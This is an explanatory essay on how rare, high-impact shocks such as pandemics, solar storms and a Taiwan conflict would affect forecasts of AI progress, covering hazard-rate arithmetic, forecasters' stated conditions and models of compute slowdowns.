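# Gray swan events in forecasts of AI progress: natural hazards, pandemics and other shocks

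## Gray swans, deep uncertainty and AI timelines

A gray swan is a rare, high-impact event that people know can happen but that planners and modelers usually leave out of their work. Examples include severe solar storms, pandemics and large volcanic eruptions. Each has happened before and will almost certainly happen again, yet few business plans or technology forecasts account for any of them.

Gray swans matter to anyone forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of capability, because they could slow its development. A storm that cut power to data centers for months would be an exogenous shock, an event that arises outside AI development and changes its pace. The delay is how much later a milestone arrives because of the shock. Adjusting a forecast for such events requires estimating how often they occur and how long a delay they would cause, which takes some vocabulary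 from the study of risk.

### Black swans and gray swans

The swan metaphor comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007). Europeans believed that all swans were white until they saw black ones in Australia. In the prologue, Taleb gives a black swan event three attributes: it lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to it; it has an extreme impact; and people afterwards construct explanations that make it look predictable.

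Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. For a turkey that a farmer has fed for a thousand days, being slaughtered just before Thanksgiving is a black swan, but for the butcher it is not. Taleb likewise says the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them.

Gray swans are Nassim Taleb's name for events that are "rare but expected", a phrase from the chapter *The Speculator and the Prostitute* in *The Black Swan*. If the heaviest person imaginable joined a thousand people in a stadium, that person would make up about half a percent of the crowd's weight. If the richest person joined instead, that person would hold about 99.9% of the crowd's wealth. Earthquake damage and war deaths are distributed like wealth, in that a single event can outweigh all the others combined. A bell curve does not fit such quantities. The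 mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot used power laws, in which the chance of an event larger than x is proportional to x^−α. With α = 3, doubling x makes that chance eight times smaller.

The estimated probability of an extreme event depends heavily on the choice of curve. On a bell curve, the stock market crash of October 1987 was a move of more than twenty standard deviations, which should happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe. Taleb writes that the crash is not an outlier on a power law with an exponent of three, and this is what he means when he calls gray swans "modelable extreme events". The model is still rough, because its estimates depend on the exponent. Someone who uses an exponent of three when the true value is two will believe that an event ten times larger is a thousand times rarer, when it is only a hundred times rarer.

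Taleb treats the 1987 crash as a black swan when it happened and a gray swan once people had learned from it. Early in the book he recalls that it "qualified as a Black Swan" on the day, and later he writes that it is not one for anyone who knows the market can crash like that.

Later writers have used the term more loosely. GARP, an association of risk managers, has described how commentators keep adding colors and animals to Taleb's original black swan. A November 2025 article from The Conversation, republished by the technology site Stuff, applies "grey swan" to shocks that people can see coming but do not, or will not, prepare for. Its AI examples include a conflict over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, and a court ruling against training models on copyrighted text. Taleb's narrower definition would not cover the court ruling, because nobody has a power law for such events.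 The looser definition is more useful for listing what a forecast leaves out, but only some items on that list have usable frequencies.

Natural hazards also differ from attacks in that expecting them can't prevent them. Taleb argues that if anyone had taken the September 11 plot seriously the day before, locked cockpit doors would have stopped it. Expecting a solar storm or a tsunami can change only how much damage it does.

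### COVID-19: foreseen in kind, surprising in detail

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international panel, published *A World at Risk* (2019) on September 18, 2019, about three months before a cluster of unexplained pneumonia appeared in Wuhan. The report warned that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy, according to The Independent's *World facing ‘acute risk of devastating disease pandemics’ which would kill millions*. When commentators called COVID-19 a black swan, Taleb complained in The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan* that he had not coined the term to supply "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us". He considered the pandemic a white swan, an event that he and others had predicted.

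Yet the pandemic surprised governments that had planned for one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) found that in 2019 many people in the UK and abroad thought it was among the world's best-prepared countries. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, and officials virtually abandoned it when they first faced the new virus.

British planners had a scenario for diseases other than flu. They based it on SARS, an earlier coronavirus, and assumed no more than around 200 deaths in the UK, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*. Hallett called this a significant error because it encouraged planners to think a new disease of this type would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic. The National (2024) put British deaths from COVID-19 at about 230,000, more than a thousand times the planning figure.

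The response was also a surprise. Hallett described the legally enforced stay-at-home order of March 23, 2020 as "hitherto unimaginable". It effectively shut down hospitality, travel and much of retail. A forecaster in 2019 with the right yearly probability of a pandemic could still have been badly wrong about its effect on any particular industry, because that effect depended on a policy nobody had planned.

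### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In March 2020, the economist John Kay wrote in *Coronavirus* that the pandemic, together with the attempts to deal with it, was a good example of "radical uncertainty". Kay and Taleb disagree less than their terms suggest, because anyone could have expected a pandemic sooner or later, but its course and the reaction to it were much harder to put odds on.

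Frank Knight, another economist, had made a related distinction in 1921. He used "risk" to mean unknowns whose odds people can calculate. A casino that takes thousands of small roulette bets faces risk in this sense, because it knows the odds on every spin and no single gambler can affect its overall result much.

Knight used "uncertainty" to describe situations in which nobody can calculate the odds. Forecasters faced this when they predicted traffic for the Channel Tunnel between England and France. They knew what they were predicting, but they had no series of similar tunnels from which to calculate a frequency, and most of their studies ignored competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, passenger numbers had still not reached the forecasts.

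Deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how a system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes. Robert Lempert and colleagues gave the term its usual meaning in 2003, and RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it similarly. Climate change is the standard example. Researchers agree that it is happening, but many hold that nobody can attach reliable probabilities to scenarios of future emissions. Others reply that if experts decline to give probabilities, people who know less will make up their own. Technical methods cannot settle this dispute, which recurs with almost every hazard that could affect AI.

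Warren Walker and colleagues divide the uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance into four levels. At the second level, analysts can still use probabilities. At the third, they can identify a few plausible scenarios but can't assign probabilities to them. At the fourth, which includes black swans, they either face a great many plausible futures or know only that they don't know what will happen.

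A single gray swan can involve two levels of uncertainty. Geologists can date past eruptions and estimate how often large ones occur, which places their frequency at the second level, but no record exists of what a very large eruption does to a modern chip industry. It therefore makes sense to estimate a shock's frequency separately from the delay it would cause, and to expect the delay estimate to be less reliable. Where even the frequency is disputed, planners can test their decisions against many possible futures instead of relying on one.

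### What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability or effect. That level needs a careful definition because the popular terms are vague. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers agree when they are below or above the cloud, but can disagree at length when they are in the mist at its edge.

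As of late 2026, it is unclear whether AI has reached AGI. AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Ord notes that a piece in *Nature* argued in February that the leading systems counted as AGI, though his own standard is higher.

So does Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. His forecast concerns AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Ord describes the distribution as it stood earlier in 2026:

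| Measure | Meaning | Kokotajlo's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mode | The single most likely year | 2028 |
| Median | The year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2030 |
| 80% interval | From the year the chance reaches 10% to the year it reaches 90% | 2027 to some point after 2050 |

The three measures differ because the curve is lopsided, with a short left side and a long tail to the right. A future milestone cannot arrive in the past, so there are only a few early years in which it could occur, but nothing similar limits how late it can be. Changes in pace also skew the curve the same way. If the remaining work would take four years at the expected pace, doubling the pace saves two years, while halving it adds four.

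The mode is the peak of the curve, and on a curve like this most of the probability lies after it. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that the milestone arrives by his most likely year. The cumulative probability reaches 50% two years later, then takes more than twenty years to reach 90%. Quoting "2030" hides nearly all of this spread. It also encourages people to declare the forecast wrong in 2031, even though it gave close to an even chance that the milestone would not have arrived by then.

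Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term. Kokotajlo's numbers imply a 28% chance during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A planner who assumed the most likely term would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

Other forecasters give distributions with the same general shape but different spreads. Ord forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and be able to take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend). His median is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years. He thinks everyone should hold a broad distribution, because a narrow one implies that well-informed people who disagree have almost no chance of being right. That argument is weaker for someone with good grounds for preferring a particular model of AI progress over its rivals, who could reasonably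 hold a narrower distribution.

The long tail matters for shocks because each extra year before the milestone is another year in which a shock could occur. Whether a curve already allows for shocks depends on its author's assumptions.

### Hazard rates

The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Its inverse is the return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. A 250-year storm has a hazard rate of about 0.4%.

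To get from a yearly rate to the chance of at least one event in T years, cut the period into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice without an event is 1 − λT/n. Multiply that by itself n times, and as the slices get shorter the product approaches exp(−λT). That is the chance of no event at all, so the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

At a yearly rate of 1%, exp(−0.03) is about 0.970, so the chance of at least one event in three years is about 3%. The chance is about 10% over ten years and about 18% over twenty. The last figure is below 20% because multiplying the rate by the number of years counts a period with two events twice.

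| Yearly rate | Return period | Over 3 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 0.6% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.4% | 250 years | 1.2% | 4% | 8% |
| 1% | 100 years | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 20 years | 14% | 39% | 63% |

The bottom row is relevant to a mistake that Taleb says he sometimes encounters. People hear "once in twenty years", assume the event happens at regular intervals, and feel safe if they are exposed for only ten years, although their chance of being hit in that time is 39%.

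The first of the formula's two assumptions is that the rate stays constant. Jeffrey Love of the US Geological Survey, speaking at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), pointed out that some phenomena change over long time scales, which undermines many statistical analyses of rare events. If the change is predictable, the sum of the yearly rates can replace λT. For example, five years at 1% followed by five at 2% gives a sum of 0.15 and a chance of about 14%.

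A constant but poorly measured rate causes more trouble. Love's example was the great magnetic storms of 1859 and 1921, which look statistically like 500-year events even though they occurred only 62 years apart. If the 500-year figure is right, the chance of at least one more such storm between 1859 and 2022 was about 28%. The second storm is therefore consistent with that figure, but it is also what we would expect if the true rate were several times higher, and the record is too short to distinguish between the two.

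The other assumption is that the years are independent, meaning that an event in one year doesn't change the chances in the next. Earthquakes violate this assumption because large ones set off others. For the same long-run average, such clustering makes at least one event in a given decade less likely than the formula gives, and several events close together more likely.

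## State what the forecast assumes about disruption

Before adjusting a forecast for shocks, a reader has to check whether the forecaster has already allowed for them. An undisrupted forecast gives the date when AI would reach a milestone without major shocks or deliberate slowdowns. An all-things-considered forecast gives the date when the forecaster actually expects AI to reach it, allowing for wars, pandemics, solar storms and government action. Forecasters use these labels inconsistently, and some have called a forecast "all-things-considered" while leaving out slowdowns.

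One way to tell an undisrupted forecast from an all-things-considered one is to imagine that a solar storm shuts down data centers for a year in 2028 and the milestone arrives late. The delay would count against an all-things-considered forecast but not against an undisrupted one, which does not cover such cases.

### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences answered a survey about the future of the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported their forecast that, "if science continues undisrupted", machines had a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The same question had produced a median of 2060 a year earlier, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so these dates are now mainly of historical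 interest. The condition is still worth studying because people often quote the 2047 figure without it.

The milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

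Respondents could interpret that wording differently. A war that stopped exports of advanced chips would slow AI badly but leave most of science unaffected, so one person might count it as a disruption of scientific activity and another might not. They might also disagree about a law against training larger models, or about whether a repeat of COVID-19 would be "major". Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves of 1,714 people, so the published median may combine forecasts based on different interpretations of the condition.

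The 50% figure is therefore a conditional probability, and turning it into a forecast for the actual world takes two more numbers: the chance of a major disruption before 2047, and the chance of reaching the milestone by then if one occurs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they are 20% and 30%. The overall chance by 2047 is then

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%

The published results contain neither number, so readers have to supply their own.

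A separate group of 774 respondents answered a question without the condition. They estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which sounds like nearly the same milestone. Their median was 2116, almost seventy years later than the other group's. Grace and colleagues mention the missing instruction about disruption as one possible reason for the gap, and the earlier questions about particular jobs as another.

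The missing instruction probably explains very little of the gap. The dates for a 10% chance already differ by ten years, 2027 versus 2037, and few AI researchers in 2023 probably expected science to break down within the next few years.

The form of the question also had a large effect. Respondents who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put the milestone 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Both groups were assuming undisrupted science, and few of the shocks that forecasters worry about would delay AI by as much as the 17-year gap between their answers. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, advises in its *FAQ* treating the results as rough estimates. Adjusting them by a year or two for shocks would make little difference given that uncertainty.

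### How the AI Futures Project changed its condition

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has used "all-things-considered" to mean different things in different forecasts. In the 2025 timelines forecast that accompanied the scenario, the phrase meant a subjective adjustment for geopolitics and macroeconomics. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo got his all-things-considered view by moving his model's dates back a year and widening the spread. The considerations he listed were mostly about the technology and the evidence for it, such as whether AI systems can keep learning after training and how far to trust a single benchmark trend.

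On August 16, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not made clear whether they were forecasting when milestones would actually appear or when they would appear if nothing held AI back. Their supplementary materials had implied that they were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. In practice they had not thought much about this adjustment, and some had explicitly forecast without it.

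They wrote that their forecasts would from then on be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", because they considered such a forecast more informative than one that tries to account for how likely various levels of slowdown are.

This makes the group's older forecasts harder to interpret. Kokotajlo's median of 2030, which Ord used to illustrate a lopsided forecast, dates from before the clarification, so an outsider cannot tell how much of its long tail was an allowance for slowdowns. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They explained that change by new measurements and faster progress in coding, but anyone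 comparing the April forecast with the August one also has to allow for a change in the stated condition.

In August, Brendan Halstead still used the old label, "all-things-considered", when he cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to account for unknown unknowns. The 60% is an undisrupted forecast with an allowance for possible errors in the model.

The group's next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 10. It forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A superhuman AI researcher, as the group defines it, is so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

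Taken literally, the November condition is narrower than the August one. An industry-wide pause would break both, but a pandemic or a solar storm would break only the August one, because the November one covers only deliberate disruption. The two conditions may well have been intended to mean the same thing. Still, a reader who wants to add the risk of solar storms has to decide whether the forecast already includes it.

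| Forecast | Stated condition | Deliberate slowdown | War or natural hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey, every task (October 2023) | No major negative disruption to scientific activity | Unclear | Out, if it disrupts science |
| Survey, every occupation (October 2023) | None | Up to the respondent | Up to the respondent |
| *AI 2027* group (before August 2026) | Unclear | In for some authors, out for others | Unclear |
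| *AI 2027* group (August 2026) | As fast as is technically feasible | Out | Out, taken literally |
| *AI 2027* group (November 2026) | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Out | In, taken literally |

### Whether to include shocks

One argument for leaving shocks out is that people who study AI progress have no special knowledge of volcanoes or of what Congress will do. If they combine a guess about such things with an estimate based on benchmark data, nobody can check either part separately. A forecast that assumes no disruption lets other people add their own estimates of the shocks and change them later without redoing the work on AI.

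Deliberate slowdowns bring a further difficulty, because a forecast can affect whether they happen. In November, Lifland and colleagues urged companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. If their forecast had included the chance that companies would listen, a more persuasive warning would have produced a later date, making the warning look less urgent. Their readers need to know what happens if nobody acts.

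Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and separately notes that a collective slowdown or pause would make timelines longer. Since he and Lifland and colleagues both leave a deliberate slowdown out of their forecasts, readers can take the difference between those forecasts as a disagreement about AI.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post that predates the August clarification, argues against leaving shocks unmentioned. Its author accepts that a forecasting model can reasonably exclude exogenous shocks, but thinks forecasters should clearly flag the omission and, if the chances are significant, ideally estimate how likely such events are. The author had seen little of this in AI forecasting, and complained that the AI Futures Project's all-things-considered forecasts did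 not mention the possibility of a conflict, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. One prediction market then put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 37%. If the true figure is even half that, a reader who forgets that the forecast assumes no such shock will be badly misled.

The August clarification partly addresses this complaint. The group now states its condition but prefers not to estimate how likely the condition is to fail.

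How much that omission matters depends mostly on how far away the milestone is. Leaving out a once-in-twenty-years shock changes the median very little for a forecaster who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but it could change Ord's median a good deal, since he forecasts 2038 for a more demanding milestone. The Taiwan post makes a similar concession in a footnote, which says that readers who are confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030 should give the argument less weight.

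Forecasters with short timelines are not exempt, though, because their distributions have long tails too.

A vague condition also makes a forecast hard to score. In August the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* and estimated that progress had been roughly 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. A less candid forecaster could use a condition as broad as "technically feasible" to blame the shortfall on a chip shortage or a cautious company, and claim to have been right about the technology.

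### Matching the forecast to its user

A modeller who wants to test a theory of AI progress should usually leave shocks out, since they add noise unrelated to the theory. Even then, the data will contain some disruption. For example, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. The series begins with models from 2019, so a trend fitted to all of it includes the COVID-19 pandemic. An "undisrupted" forecast based on that trend therefore assumes no more disruption than in the years since 2019, and a modeller who lowers it to account for a pandemic of the same size is partly counting the effect twice.

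Policy planners need both versions because they make different kinds of decisions. An official deciding when safety rules must be ready should look at the early part of the undisrupted curve, because having the rules a few years too soon is a much smaller problem than having them too late. An official planning job training for the 2040s needs the all-things-considered curve, because the training will take place in the world as it turns out, including any disruptions. The gap between the curves also indicates how much attention the shocks deserve. Planners may also want a forecast that assumes one particular shock. The Taiwan post, for example, asks for a forecast of AI timelines in the event of a war.

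A prediction market has less choice about whether to account for disruption, because its contracts pay out on what happens. A trader who ignored wars and storms would tend to lose money to one who considered them. The market could instead run a conditional contract, which cancels all trades if a major disruption occurs, but somebody would have to define "major disruption" precisely enough to settle arguments over money, which is hard. For example, the Taiwan post expresses doubt that the invasion markets count blockades, which could also cut off the supply of chips.

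Publishing both versions is the best default for a forecast with a mixed audience. The forecaster has to make one extra estimate, which may be poor, but readers who distrust it can use the figure that assumes no disruption.

### How comparing unlike medians goes wrong

Suppose two forecasters agree about the technology. Both think that, without disruption, the chance of reaching some milestone is 35% by the end of 2030 and rises by five percentage points a year after that. The chance reaches 50% at the end of 2033, and the first forecaster publishes that date.

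The second forecaster includes a 25% chance that a shock sets the milestone back four years. With no shock, the chance of reaching it by the end of 2034 is 55%. With the shock, it is only what it would otherwise have been four years earlier, 35%. The overall chance is

0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 35% = 50%

so the second forecaster publishes a median at the end of 2034. A reader who sees only the two dates will conclude that the second forecaster is more skeptical about AI, when the whole difference comes from the shock.

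The opposite mistake, seeing agreement where there is none, is harder to notice. If both forecasters had published the end of 2033, the second would have to expect faster technical progress to reach the same date with a shock included. Averaging the two medians doesn't help, because the result is neither a forecast without shocks nor one that fully includes them. A reader who adds an allowance for shocks to the second forecast will count them twice and get a date about a year too late.

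Grace and colleagues compare their survey's median of 2047 with a median of 2039 from the same year on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so its forecasts should account for possible disruption, which the survey's figure leaves out. Including that possibility would move the survey's median later than 2047 and widen the gap beyond eight years. The milestones also differ, because a general AI system need not beat people at every task, and this may matter more than the assumption about disruption.

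### Writing the assumption down

A good statement names the events that the forecast leaves out, and says how large a delay has to be before it counts. Without a threshold, any late shipment of chips could void the forecast. It also gives the chance that the condition will fail, and the median with that chance included. The whole thing fits in one sentence, here with the numbers from the example above:

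> There is a 50% chance of reaching this milestone by the end of 2033 if no war, pandemic, natural disaster or deliberate slowdown delays AI development by more than six months. There is a 25% chance of such a delay, which would probably last about four years. Including this possibility moves the median to the end of 2034.

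## Trace how a shock would reach AI development

A forecaster who gives a figure like the four-year delay in that example needs to explain what AI developers would lose in the shock and how long they would take to get it back. Developers depend on new chips, electricity, working data centers, investors, researchers and government cooperation. A shock may cut off only one of these.

### Six channels

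A shock would reach AI development most slowly through the supply of new chips. If a chip factory stops, data centers keep running on the chips they have, and their owners are affected only when they want to expand. Chip factories depend on materials from a few places, so an event far from any AI company can interrupt production.

A blackout stops every chip in the affected area at once but usually does the hardware no lasting harm, so the delay depends on how fast the power returns. If the outage is local, a company can move its work elsewhere, but a war could cut power too widely for that. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post written during the war over Iran, says China and the United States would both need much longer to develop powerful AI if they destroyed each other's power grids with electromagnetic weapons or attacked each other with large-scale cyberwarfare.

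Repairing a damaged data center takes longer than restoring its power, because the owner also has to replace the chips. But companies have spread their data centers over many sites, so only a war or an enormous disaster could destroy a large share of them.

A financial crisis can slow AI development without destroying anything, because developers depend on investors to pay for chips and buildings long before revenue arrives. The same commenter points out that a halt in trade between the US and China could cause such a crisis in both countries.

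Researchers can fall ill, lose their visas or go off to fight. Losing them used to be a separate problem from losing chips, but AI now does a good deal of the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says Anthropic's staff informally report that internal AI models speed up their work about twelvefold. If AI only multiplies what each person can do, losing half the staff still halves the work done. The loss is smaller if AI can do the missing people's work, but the AI needs chips to run.

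Governments can affect all the other channels. In an emergency they can ration electricity, block chip exports or take over data centers, and they can also spend heavily on AI.

### Losing new chips and losing installed ones

A developer's available compute is a stock that grows with new deliveries. Suppose a company has 1 unit of compute today and plans to double it every year. To have 2 units after one year, 4 after two and 8 after three, it needs yearly deliveries of 1, 2 and 4 units. The table shows how three shocks would change that plan. "Behind" means how much earlier the company would have had the same compute without the shock.

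| Shock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the installed chips destroyed, deliveries as planned | 1.5 units, 5 months behind | 3.5 units, 2 months behind | 7.5 units, 1 month behind |
| No deliveries for a year, then deliveries as planned | 1 unit, 12 months behind | 3 units, 5 months behind | 7 units, 2 months behind |
| No deliveries for a year, then the schedule restarts a year late | 1 unit, 12 months behind | 2 units, 12 months behind | 4 units, 12 months behind |

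Destroying half the chips does the most harm in the first weeks, when experiments stop and customers lose service, but the company soon adds so many chips that the missing ones hardly matter. The lasting delay is in the bottom row, where the factories have lost a year of their own growth. A blockade that ends with every factory intact resembles the middle row, while a war that destroys factories or stops anyone from building new ones resembles the bottom row or worse.

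These results depend on rapid growth. If the stock grew by only 20% a year, a company that lost half its chips would still be about three years behind after a year of normal deliveries.

### How concentrated advanced chip making is

Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and nearly all of those come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips designed by other companies, such as Nvidia. In 2020 TSMC announced that it would build factories in the United States. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first Arizona factory was increasing its output and contributing to profits. TSMC planned to move equipment into the second in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and had begun preparing the site for a fourth.

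TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. On July 1, President Trump said that the expansion in Arizona would give the US 50% of the chip market. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied the next day that the US was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). He said TSMC had 16 plants under construction or planned on the island, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026).

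Kung's count includes plants that are only planned, and some of the 16 do advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. He also had a political reason to show the industry was not leaving. Still, 16 new plants in Taiwan against four in Arizona suggest that Taiwan's share will fall slowly. Two weeks later, TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in the US, and Taiwan's government responded that it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

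Building a replacement also takes years. In Arizona, about six years passed between the announcement and the first factory's increase in output, even in peacetime and with TSMC's own engineers available to help.

### From lost compute to lost time

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the delay in AI capabilities that slower growth in compute would cause, using METR's time horizon as the measure of capability.

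In the model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the compute counts as twice as good. Companies improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so progress would slow down unless companies kept adding compute for experiments.

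Assuming that compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, the result is

growth rate of horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The other term, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic quality divided by the growth rate of experimental compute. One estimate of r for OpenAI is about 0.95, so algorithms contribute almost half of all progress.

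Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues treat ε × (1 + r) as a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute, for example from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

They estimated how much compute OpenAI used for research and training between 2018 and 2025, drawing partly on its tax filings and excluding the chips that serve customers. To check that ε is constant, they tested two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single value of ε, about 0.45, fitted both families well. It explained about 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute. At that value, ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. However,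 two families are limited evidence, and the returns appeared to level off for the largest models.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown moved the forecast for a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and delayed it by seven years at 80%. The slowdown delays distant milestones most, because companies reach the nearer ones before it begins. When the calculation allowed for returns leveling off, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

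These are the effects of a company gradually spending less than the trend would require, so they are not estimates of what a war or a solar storm would do. The model's dates are also outdated, because AI has progressed faster than it assumed. The model started from a horizon that doubled every seven months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was 3.6 months and that the longest horizon of any public model was 27 hours.

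### A worked example

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27) = 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 9.5 months, so AI would reach a one-month horizon in September 2027.

If a shock immediately halved the growth rate of compute and the slowdown lasted, each doubling in the model would take 7.2 months, and 2.63 doublings would take about 19 months. The milestone would slip nine and a half months, to June 2028.

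The formula describes progress after algorithmic research has adjusted to a new rate of compute growth, so it does not capture the immediate effect of a sudden shock. If chip deliveries stopped tomorrow, researchers could keep experimenting with the chips they had. If doubling experimental compute doubles the rate at which researchers find improvements, the paper's estimates imply that a year without compute growth would still bring about 30% of a normal year's progress. AI would be about eight months behind at the end of that year, and the remaining four months of delay would appear gradually as the missed experiments slowed later progress.

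### Whether progress still depends on compute

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

For example, the older models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but later training made them differ in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

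This weakens the compute model less than it seems to. The model already includes algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, though Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold. In the model, algorithms cannot keep improving this fast without more compute for experiments. Small training runs do not contradict this, because a company can make a modest final run after using far more compute to test ideas. Whitfill and colleagues, where they need a figure, assume that training takes only about a tenth of research compute. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

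Stronger evidence against the model comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mainly because AI was doing more of the research. Compute growth had not accelerated. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that this rules out the strictest view of compute as a bottleneck, on which extra labor makes little difference, although he thinks a bottleneck could still appear later. Whitfill and colleagues assume something close to that strict view, since experimental compute is the only limit on algorithmic progress in their main model. Outsiders can't fully check METR's finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

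Cotra's analysis of the same assessment suggests that compute still matters a lot. She estimates that researchers needed to work perhaps ten times as fast for overall progress to double, partly because compute for experiments limits what extra labor can achieve. Her simple formula weights labor and experimental compute equally. If a shock halved experimental compute but didn't affect labor, researchers would find improvements about 71% as fast as before (1/√2). But AI systems that do research also run on chips, and if their work fell by half too, the rate would drop to 50%.

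Some algorithms also show their full value only in very large training runs, so a company short of chips could not benefit from them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers this effect real but probably small, given how often he thinks companies measure their progress.

A forecaster can allow for the dispute by varying how much AI progress depends on compute growth. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the worked example, that shortens the delay from nine and a half months to just under eight. If compute growth matters only half as much as their main model assumes, the delay falls to about three months.

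### A conflict over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would cut off more new chips than any other shock that people regularly put odds on. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a 37% chance of an invasion before 2030 from Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money. Manifold also gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027. The post gives the age of China's leader, Xi Jinping, as 72, so these odds date from between June 2025 and June 2026.

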